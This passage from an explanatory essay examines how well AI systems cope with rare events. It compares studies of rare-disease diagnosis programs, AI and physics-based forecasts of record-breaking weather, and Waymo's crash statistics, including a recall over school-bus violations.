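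Zhao and colleagues removed exact copies of test cases from DeepRare's case bank. For two of the hospitals, they also tested on recent patients and put only older ones in the bank. These precautions don't stop a web search from finding the article that first described a test patient. Their results by source show where this might matter:

| Source of the cases | Cases | Correct disease first, DeepSeek-V3 alone | Correct disease first, DeepRare |
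|---|---|---|---|
| Published literature (MME) | 40 | 5% | 70% |
| Shared by patients (MyGene2) | 146 | 21% | 73% |
| Submitted by researchers (RAMEDIS) | 624 | 40% | 73% |
| Published literature (LIRICAL) | 370 | 33% | 56% |
| Published literature (DDD) | 2,283 | 34% | 43% |
| Hannover clinic | 88 | 42% | 57% |
| Boston hospital | 1,875 | 15% | 29% |
| Xinhua Hospital | 975 | 42% | 58% |

Searching added about 15 percentage points on each of the three sets of hospital records, but between 23 and 65 points on four of the other five sets. The exception, DDD, has 2,150 diseases among its 2,283 cases, so a search probably finds few similar patients.

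The larger gains may have come from DeepRare finding the original reports or similar ones. Published cases also tend to be typical and well described, as Zhao and colleagues point out, which may have made them easier to match with a textbook description. Either way, the public sets probably overstate how well the system would do in a clinic. But neither explanation easily accounts for DeepRare beating the five physicians, because that test used Xinhua's own patient records.

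A newer system, liteOdyssey, shows a similar gap. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written diagnostic procedure and medical databases to search. The system ranked the correct disease first in 59.3% of 1,243 public cases covering 722 diseases, compared with 26.5% for the same model working from memory. In 515 private cases from the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network, it ranked the correct disease first only 20.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% from memory, and included it in its top five 31.8% of the time.

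The network's patients are also much harder to diagnose, since a standard workup had already failed for each of them. So the drop doesn't show how much familiar cases raised the public scores. The network's specialists eventually diagnosed all 515, but only because Nguyen and colleagues excluded patients who still had no diagnosis. The specialists could also examine patients and order tests, so 20.4% against 100% isn't a fair comparison either. The gap does show how much diagnostic work remained after the symptoms were written down.

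### Diseases with only a handful of recorded cases

In the Boston study, the specialists diagnosed a woman called Kyra with a rare muscle disease about a week before her 28th birthday, nearly 20 years after her first symptoms. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) cites a charity's count of only 60 published cases of her disease. Almost no doctor has seen any of them, but a program that can search the literature has access to all 60. A doctor who meets few patients with a disease has little training data on it, whereas a program has little only if few descriptions of the disease exist anywhere it can reach.

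Zhao and colleagues tried to measure DeepRare's accuracy on the rarest diseases by looking at those with ten or fewer test cases. It was right more than 80% of the time for 31.8% of these diseases, compared with 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. This measure is rough because one lucky guess gives a score of 100% on a disease with a single test case, and a disease that is scarce in the test set may have many descriptions elsewhere.

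Nguyen and colleagues have better evidence from 150 public cases of diseases that they could not link to Orphanet, a major rare-disease catalogue, often because the diseases were newly described or poorly indexed. The model ranked the correct disease first in only 10.7% of these cases from memory. It did so in 60.7% with liteOdyssey's databases and procedure, about the same rate as on the public cases overall.

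Both database access and the procedure contributed to that gain. On a stricter scoring rule, the model got 6% of these cases right from memory, 30.7% when it could search the same sources without following the procedure, and 60.7% when it also followed the procedure. For instance, the procedure requires the model to compare its leading diagnosis with rarer diseases that match the patient's symptoms more specifically. Clinicians refined the procedure by studying the model's mistakes on 50 cases covering 43 diseases, and it worked almost equally well on the 679 diseases that weren't used to develop it.

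The skill of weighing evidence about a rare disease seems to carry over from one disease to another, which matters for the argument that AI will lag. What a model learns by training directly on examples may transfer less well. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained this way often did worse on patients from a different source, which suggests that they had memorised particular links between diseases and symptoms.

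DeepRare fails mostly by misjudging how much each symptom matters or by confusing similar diseases. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the correct disease was not in its top five. In 41%, it had given some symptoms too much or too little weight, and in 38.5% it had chosen a disease that looks almost the same as the correct one. Factual errors and misused sources accounted for only 5%. More examples might help it weigh symptoms better, but many of the lookalikes can be told apart only with a genetic test. Adding gene data raised DeepRare's score from 39.9% to 69.1% on one group of 168 patients.

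Pooling still can't help with a disease that nobody has described. Researchers discover about 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year, so some undiagnosed patients probably have one that isn't in any database yet.

### What a written case leaves out

Before a case reaches a program like DeepRare, a doctor has picked out the signs worth recording, such as a child's unusually low-set ears, and left out many ordinary details. The average patient in Xinhua's test set was described by four standard terms. Ranking diseases from those terms doesn't show that a program would have noticed the signs itself.

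The five physicians in the DeepRare comparison worked only from text, so they couldn't watch a patient walk or ask another question, as doctors normally can. Their score of 54.6% is a fair baseline for diagnosing from notes, but it probably understates how well doctors diagnose patients in person.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnoses step by step and chooses which tests to order. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. However, the comparison took place in a controlled simulation, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The doctors were also generalists, not rare-disease specialists, and a complex case doesn't necessarily involve a rare disease.

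DeepRare's tests also skipped the step of suspecting a rare disease, since every patient in them had one. Suppose that one in 1,000 patients at an ordinary clinic has an undiagnosed rare disease, and that a program catches every such patient but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise about ten false alarms for each real case. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that DeepRare is mainly for patients whose doctors already suspect a rare disease.

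Other software looks for patients whom nobody has suspected of having a rare disease. The medical publisher JMIR reports that ThinkRare, a program at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, has led to 21 new rare-disease diagnoses. Larger tests in normal practice would give stronger evidence. According to WAM's *Chinese research team develops AI-powered diagnostic system for rare diseases* (2026), DeepRare's team planned in February to test it on 20,000 real cases within six months. According to a comment in BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), DeepRare's clinical impact "remains to be proven".

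### Diagnosis when there is no time

A patient who has waited five years for a diagnosis can usually wait another hour while a program searches the literature. In the Boston study, the model took about six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News, which is very fast for a specialist's backlog but longer than Sullenberger had to land after the bird strike.

In the test closest to an emergency, researchers gave o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, the records of 76 cases from a Boston emergency department. They compared its answers with those of two experienced physicians at three points between arrival and admission. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Model Outperforms Doctors To Diagnose Rare Diseases* reports that graders who didn't know which answers came from the model rated them as good as the physicians' or better at every stage. The model did especially well on arrival, when the least information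 was available. The emergency cases were not a collection of rare diseases, despite the article's headline.

KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model identified the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested that this was the cause.

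The model worked from records after the event, so nobody had to act on its answers while a patient deteriorated. A newborn with dangerously high ammonia in the blood needs treatment before anyone knows which inherited disorder is responsible. The doctor has to choose a treatment that will help with several possible causes, watch what happens and change the treatment if it doesn't work. A score for naming the right disease doesn't measure that skill, and a model may not learn it well from finished case reports, which were written by people who already knew the answer.

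## Record-breaking weather as a test of going beyond the data

Record-breaking weather tests whether a system can extrapolate, because the event is more extreme than anything measured at that place before, whereas rare diseases mostly test whether a system can use cases already on record.

Physics-based forecasting models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for how air and heat move through it. The equations work the same way at 41°C as at 39°C, so an old record of 40°C has no effect on them. AI weather models learn from past weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which engineers train a neural network on about 40 years of data to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state, then feed each forecast back in to produce the next. If the network has learned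 only how weather behaves within the range of those 40 years, its forecasts should be worse for record-breaking weather.

Both kinds of model can forecast the same days, and researchers can soon check which forecast was closer to the actual weather. Thousands of local records are broken every year, so researchers don't have to rely on a few famous cases. The laws of physics also stay the same, whereas engineers keep changing the software that fails.

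Past predictions of how much data it would take to forecast from past weather alone have been badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate of about 10^30 years. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, but those measures mostly reflect ordinary weather.

### Hidden storms and borrowed ones

To test extrapolation, Sun and colleagues (2025, *PNAS*) removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of an AI model called FourCastNet, then checked whether it could forecast such storms. According to *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), FourCastNet did substantially better when its training data included those storms.

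This is good evidence that the examples mattered, because the researchers controlled the model's training data, but it covers only one model and one kind of storm. The missing examples could also come from simulation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that a network trained without the most extreme rainstorms in its record could still generate storms more extreme than any it had trained on.

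An event can break every record in one region and still resemble something that has happened elsewhere. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data of two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes a study which found that both models had forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. The researchers attributed this to training data on similar weather systems in other parts of the world. They call this transfer "translocation", to distinguish it from extrapolation.

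The forecast of Dubai's rain is a good example of the benefit of training a network on weather records from around the world. The atmosphere obeys the same physical laws everywhere, so a network can use what it learned from storms in one country to forecast a storm in another, provided that the storms develop in a similar way. The Dubai case doesn't show that the network could forecast a storm unlike any in the worldwide record. One successful forecast is also weak evidence of how often such transfer works.

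### A quarter of a million local records

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test using ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into about 244,000 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They searched 2020 for readings beyond those limits and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

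The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). Its advantage was greatest at lead times of a few days or less. The researchers found the same pattern in data from 2018.

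The AI forecasts tended to be too cool during heat records, too warm during cold records and too calm during wind records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues say the models behaved as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They conclude that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

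The test is less powerful than the large number of records suggests, because a single heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells. The records are also local and monthly. A January heat record in Madrid might be an ordinary temperature there in April, so the network may have had plenty of examples of that temperature in Madrid. The difficulty would then come from an unusual combination of temperature and season, which is less novel than a temperature that has never occurred.

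### Why a perfect forecast would also fall short

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026) that these results don't establish a failure to extrapolate, as did Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues in *Beyond the record* (October 2026). The AI models in Zhang's test give a single number for each place and time, and their training pushes that number towards the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can be extreme.

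Suppose the difference between a day's temperature and the seasonal norm is the sum of a signal, which can be predicted from today's weather, and independent noise, which can't. Both have the same bell-shaped distribution, centered on zero. A perfect forecaster of the average would predict the signal exactly and treat the noise as zero.

Now take only the days that turned out to be 10 degrees above normal. Since the two parts have the same distribution, neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, and each contributed 5 degrees on average. The perfect forecast for those days was therefore only 5 degrees above normal on average. On days 12 degrees above normal it was 6, so the shortfall grew from 5 degrees to 6 as the heat became more extreme. In general, for an outcome y degrees from normal,

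average forecast = y × (variance of signal) / (variance of signal + variance of noise)

When the signal and noise have equal variances, the forecast averages half the outcome. If the signal makes up 90% of the total variance, the forecast still falls short by a tenth on average. The shortfall grows linearly with the outcome, much as Zhang and colleagues observed, although this forecaster has no cap and would predict 20 degrees above normal if the signal were that large. The forecaster also makes no systematic error. On days when it forecasts 5 degrees above normal, the outcome averages 5 degrees above normal. The shortfall appears only because we picked the days by their outcome, which favours days when noise pushed the temperature up.

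Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general version that holds for any distribution. A perfect forecast of the mean underestimates, on average, outcomes chosen because they exceed a threshold, and raising the threshold can't reduce the average shortfall. Real tests combine many places and dates, so the relationship between threshold and shortfall may be less regular.

The same reasoning explains why such a forecaster predicts too few records. In the example with equal variances, suppose a record is three standard deviations above normal. The perfect forecast follows only the signal, which varies less than the temperature, so it would reach the record only about once for every 120 times the temperature did.

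But selection can't explain why HRES did better. Suppose HRES forecasts the correct signal plus random noise that is unrelated to the noise in the real weather. On days 10 degrees above normal, its signal averages 5 degrees above normal and its noise averages zero, so it also forecasts 5 degrees above normal on average. Its noise makes its typical error larger than that of the average forecast. Wessel and colleagues say that judging only observed records favours a forecast like HRES. In this simple case, it would favour HRES when counting how many records each forecast caught, but not when measuring the size of the errors.

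Selection alone doesn't explain the timing either. It should matter least a day or two ahead, when most of the coming weather is predictable, but HRES had its largest advantage then. The AI forecasts may also have been closer to normal than a perfect average would be, HRES may have predicted extremes too readily, or the data used as the truth may have favoured HRES.

### Zhang's check and the choice of truth

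Zhang and colleagues knew about this selection problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasters only when a disaster strikes, the best strategy is to always predict disaster. As a check, they compared HRES with a version of GraphCast only on occasions when both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, although this comparison included far fewer cases.

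This check addresses selection by outcome but not uncertainty about what the weather was. Weather stations don't cover the whole world, so researchers estimate the temperature in each grid cell. ERA5 is one estimate, and the operational analysis, which the European centre prepares as starting conditions for HRES, is another. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

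In their main test, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5, on which the models had trained, and HRES's errors against its own operational analysis. This is standard practice, intended to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two estimates. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and measured each model's errors both ways. For heat records in ERA5, with forecasts made two days ahead, the typical errors in degrees Celsius were:

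| Data used as the truth | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Operational analysis | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Both rows use the same forecasts and the same records, but a different model does better in each. The reversal also occurred when Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only cases where both models had forecast a heat record, as in Zhang's check.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues measured every model against the operational analysis, using AI versions intended for operational forecasting, and HRES again performed best. But the operational analysis comes from the same forecasting system as HRES, so it may contain some of the same errors. The temperature results are therefore weak evidence that HRES extrapolates better. The wind results are stronger evidence, because HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records whichever estimate Van Velthoven and colleagues used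 to choose the records or measure the errors.

### Forecasts that give a range

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of what might happen. The European centre runs its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. AI developers now train models that generate ensembles too. An ensemble can give a reasonable warning of a record even if its average forecast is well below the record.

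Wessel and colleagues compared this physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 also scored 24% better at predicting the chance of a record three days ahead, on a measure that penalises both missed records and false alarms.

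On July 19, 2022, for example, London was hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

Wessel and colleagues corrected many of the physics-based ensemble's misses with a standard statistical adjustment fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. It cut the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast to between 9% and 16%. The adjusted ensemble predicted records too often, so it still scored worse than the AI ensembles overall. But weather services normally adjust their forecasts, so the raw difference of around 30 percentage points overstates the AI models' advantage in practice.

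Measurements from 5,778 weather stations also showed a smaller gap. Between 50% and 52% of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble, so the AI ensembles were still better. Station measurements are more independent evidence than either estimate of the global weather, although both estimates use station data.

Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. They counted a reading as a record if it exceeded everything from 1979 to 2017. But according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021, so some of the records may have been less extreme than weather in the training data for the same place.

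### Records broken by a wide margin

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using every year from 1979 to 2021 as their baseline. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one for 2022. To compare places with different climates, they measured how far each reading went beyond the old record, in standard deviations of that month's yearly extremes.

Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat records, and 55% to 62% better when the researchers raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the old record. The AI ensembles gained this larger advantage mainly by giving fewer false alarms, not by better forecasting the extreme heat that occurred. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it appeared in ERA5. The larger advantage therefore doesn't necessarily contradict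 the idea of a cap.

Only 28 readings in the year were that hot, and some probably came from the same heatwaves. On those 28, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's by a measure that includes only the cases that occurred. That measure has the same selection problem, and the sample is very small. The study provides good evidence that AI ensembles handle the risk of record heat well overall, but very little evidence about the most extreme heat.

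The choice of data may also explain some of the false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the old records from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of the physics-based ensemble. A model that usually runs a little hotter than ERA5 in some region would appear to predict too many records there. The AI ensembles kept most of their advantage on the more extreme heat when the researchers used the operational analysis as the truth, but three of the four generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble near the old record.

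The cold results are better evidence of extrapolation. On the 203 readings at least two standard deviations below the old cold record, WeatherNext 2's average error in the extreme part of the range was 0.38 degrees, about half the physics-based ensemble's 0.74. All four AI ensembles improved on the cases that occurred, so fewer false alarms can't explain the result.

For wind, the advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. Two of the AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast, were better than the physics-based ensemble two days in advance but slightly worse at ten days for the most extreme winds. ArchesWeatherGen was better throughout. GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was worse at every margin.

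### Missed records and false alarms

Zhang also co-wrote the paper that comes closest to a reply from his side, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compared HRES with the single forecasts of three AI models for 2022. HRES generally won when they scored only the records that occurred, as it had in the earlier study, but the AI model Aurora generally won when they also penalised false alarms. They conclude that HRES's advantage appears to depend on scoring only the records that occurred.

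The two models make different kinds of mistake. The table combines forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

| Type of record | Records HRES missed | HRES record forecasts that were wrong | Records Aurora missed | Aurora record forecasts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47% | 65% | 73% | 29% |
| Cold | 49% | 46% | 65% | 22% |
| Wind | 62% | 62% | 90% | 36% |

HRES forecast about 52% more heat records than occurred, while Aurora forecast 62% fewer. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES caught 53 and gave 99 false alarms, while Aurora caught 27 and gave 11 false alarms. Choosing HRES over Aurora would catch 26 more records but would also give 88 more false alarms, or between three and four for each extra record caught.

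Which model is better depends on the user. If a city acts only when a model forecasts a record, and an unexpected heat record costs it ten times as much as a false alarm, it should prefer HRES. Alternatively, it could keep Aurora and act on forecasts slightly below the record. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about coming extremes, although Pangu-Weather's contained the least. The models differed mainly in how readily they forecast an extreme.

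No score in this comparison is neutral. The one that favoured Aurora penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which suits models that rarely predict extremes. Rankings were mixed on a third score, but it is calculated after adjusting each model's forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible, so it measures how good the forecasts could be rather than how good they were when issued.

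### Strong winds and the laws behind them

Tropical cyclones show the same contrast between predicting where an extreme will be and predicting how strong it will get. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. FGN predicted the storm's position better than the European centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms whose tracks they could compare. But it usually underestimated the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer.

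A failure to extrapolate could cause this, but so could the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and FGN's developers trained it on ERA5 and then on operational analyses. A network that accurately reproduced the storms in ERA5 would still underestimate the winds of real ones. More years of the same data wouldn't fix this, but better wind measurements might.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues provide different evidence about what AI weather models learn. They trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. On ERA5 data, one network's predictions remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the ordinary version. By contrast, solving the physical equations backwards fails quickly because tiny errors grow very fast.

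A network that had learned the full equations should fail in the same way. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air. The network learns how large weather patterns usually develop without learning all the small-scale physics, which apparently helps it on ordinary days. The backward forecasts don't test whether those patterns still hold in weather far outside the record.

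### How far weather resembles an emergency

AI weather models aren't independent of the physical models they compete with. The training data in ERA5 come from combining observations with a physical model that has grid cells about 31 kilometres wide. Most AI models also rely on a physical model to prepare the starting conditions for each forecast. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that if physical modelling deteriorated, the data and starting conditions for AI models would deteriorate too. (Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations are now appearing.)

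The evidence therefore concerns learning from examples that people had already organised using the laws of physics. Few other emergencies have such records. Hospital notes and company outage reports, for example, have gaps that equations cannot fill.

Combining AI and physical models may work better than using either alone. The review that describes the Dubai study also covers the July 2023 floods in North China, for which researchers used an AI model's forecasts to set the conditions at the edges of a regional physical model. This extended useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5. This is a single event, and global tests of rainfall records are harder to run. Zhang and colleagues left rainfall out of their test because ERA5 rainfall data have large regional biases.

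These studies also didn't measure how well human forecasters do. They compared AI with a physics-based program, and the statistical adjustment in Wessel's study only stood in for the fuller process at a weather service, where meteorologists combine several models and apply their own judgment. An AI model could therefore beat the raw physics-based forecast without beating the forecasters who use it.

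Like the medical models that worked from old patient records, the weather models didn't have to act on their answers. When a hospital's power fails during a record heatwave, someone has to decide which patients to move and how to keep the others cool.

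## Unusual road events and driverless cars

Rare failures on the road mostly involve familiar things in new combinations. The training data for a driverless car will include thousands of traffic lights, fire engines, cones and pedestrians, but perhaps no scene in which a firefighter waves traffic through a red light and around a row of cones. Physical laws make record weather easier to forecast, but they are less useful here because the right response depends on what other people intend and what the rules allow.

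Fleets keep meeting new scenes even though they drive much farther than any person could. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives the company's estimate that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so the fleet drives nearly five lifetimes' worth of miles each week.

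Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100,000 kinds of odd scene and each occurs on average once in a billion miles. The fleet would meet an odd scene every 10,000 miles, or about 400 a week. After 271 million miles, roughly Waymo's total by the end of June, it would still not have met about three quarters of the kinds, so around 300 of the 400 scenes each week would be of a new kind.

Most of those scenes would cause no trouble. A car can steer around a sofa on the road without identifying it as a sofa. Other scenes require some understanding. Cones across a lane may mean workers have closed it, or the cones may have fallen off a truck.

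### Why each improvement costs so much

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress in driving is a "march of nines". The first nine is a demonstration that works 90% of the time, the second is 99%, and the third is 99.9%. He said each nine takes the same amount of work as the one before. He guessed that his team got through two or three nines in his five years there, and said more remained.

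The work needed to remove each failure rises quickly under this rule. In a million attempts, moving from 90% to 99% reliability removes 90,000 failures, while moving from 99.9% to 99.99% removes only 900. If both steps take the same amount of work, each failure removed in the later step takes a hundred times as much.

Karpathy's rule of thumb came from experience, and it may be optimistic if the work consists only of collecting more driving data. Under the power laws used earlier for the missing mass, cutting the chance of meeting something new tenfold always takes more than ten times as much data, and far more when the tail is thick. Liu and Feng also expected the cost of handling an event to rise steeply as the event gets rarer, though they illustrated this with a sketched curve, not measurements. Simulated scenes, such as those from Waymo's world model, are an attempt to avoid waiting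 for the data.

Engineers also have to wait longer to find out whether they have fixed a rare fault. If the fault occurs once in 100 million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week will take about six months on average to encounter it.

### How often the cars crash

The newest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company estimated how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Compared with that estimate, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was to blame.

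The reduction varied a good deal by type of crash:

| Injury crashes by type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | -96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | -48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | -93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | -97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | -82% |
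| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | -86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | -59% |
| Involving a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | -82% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the overall reduction. The smaller improvement in rear-end crashes is unsurprising, because a careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over being hit from behind.

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers, gives confidence intervals for an earlier period, ending in September 2025. It adjusts the human crash rates for the hours at which the cars drive, since people crash more at night. Over 127 million miles, the cars' rate of injury crashes was 82% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%), their rate of airbag crashes was 86% lower (80% to 93%), and their rate of serious or fatal crashes was 90% lower (78% to 100%).

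Driverless cars have had so few serious crashes that chance could still affect the estimated reduction. The newest percentages imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the human figure as exact, a count of 3 is consistent with a true reduction between 85% and 99%.

Researchers outside Waymo have checked the general result. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that companies must file with the US government. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

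According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. For injury crashes alone, the institute found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The institute still relied on Waymo for the mileage, because US law doesn't require companies to report it and Waymo's competitors don't publish enough to calculate a rate.

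Fatal crashes are too rare for a useful comparison between Waymo and human drivers. At the rate Liu and Feng give, about one per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had between two and three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 7% chance of having none. Because fatal crashes are so rare, Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths.

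### Which drivers and which roads

The human drivers in these comparisons are average ones, including people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Infobae reports another objection, that many of them drive old cars without automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study that tested this by comparing its cars with recent models only. The reduction in property damage claims fell from 88% to 86%, so the age of the cars doesn't explain much. (The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study.)

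Nobody has made the same comparison with attentive, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The crash rates therefore show that the cars are safer than human drivers overall, but not that they match a skilled driver who is paying attention. Waymo does use a computer model of an attentive, sober driver when it simulates individual conflicts.

Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports from several companies and found that about half of driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. Among crashes that a person would probably have reported, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which closed about two fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether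 or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how large the injury reduction would be if every car carried a passenger.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. People have to drive in whatever conditions they meet, while a company can keep its cars out of the places and weather they handle badly.

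### Safer on average but worse in rare scenes

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime, because otherwise their crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers. This is a good argument for situations that come up regularly, such as another driver running a red light, but a much weaker one for rare situations, because overall crash rates mostly reflect common crashes.

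Suppose, using invented numbers, that over 100 million miles human drivers have 400 injury crashes in ordinary driving and driverless cars have 70. Over the same distance, each group also encounters 100 unusual events, such as a flooded street or a police officer directing traffic against the lights. Human drivers crash in 2 of these events and driverless cars in 20.

| Injury crashes per 100 million miles (invented) | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
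|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 400 | 70 |
| 100 strange scenes | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 402 | 90 |

The driverless cars have 78% fewer crashes overall, even though they are ten times as likely to crash in an unusual scene. Someone who saw only the totals could not detect this weakness. A city would still be right to prefer the driverless cars if all crashes were equally bad.

That could change if the strange crashes are more severe. If one in 400 ordinary crashes were fatal but one in four strange ones were, human drivers would have 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and driverless cars about 5.2. Driverless cars would then have far fewer crashes overall but more than three times as many fatal ones.

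The record of about three serious crashes in 271 million miles makes a large hidden toll so far unlikely. But it can't cover events that haven't happened yet, such as a major earthquake in a city full of driverless cars, and it leaves out harm other than crashes. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that combined safety figures can serve as public relations, playing down unusual cases and traffic jams.

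### School buses, closed roads and a pedestrian under a car

In the United States, drivers must normally stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The bus and lights are familiar objects, but the rule is unusual because the car must wait for as long as the lights flash, even if the road ahead is clear.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect in which Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began a preliminary investigation in October 2025. Waymo announced a recall that December, which consisted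 of a software update for more than 3,000 cars.

The new software didn't end the violations. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), Waymo said all the cars had it by November 17, 2025, yet most of the reported incidents happened after that. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the repair had worked. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. It reported no collisions in its recall filing. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating separately.

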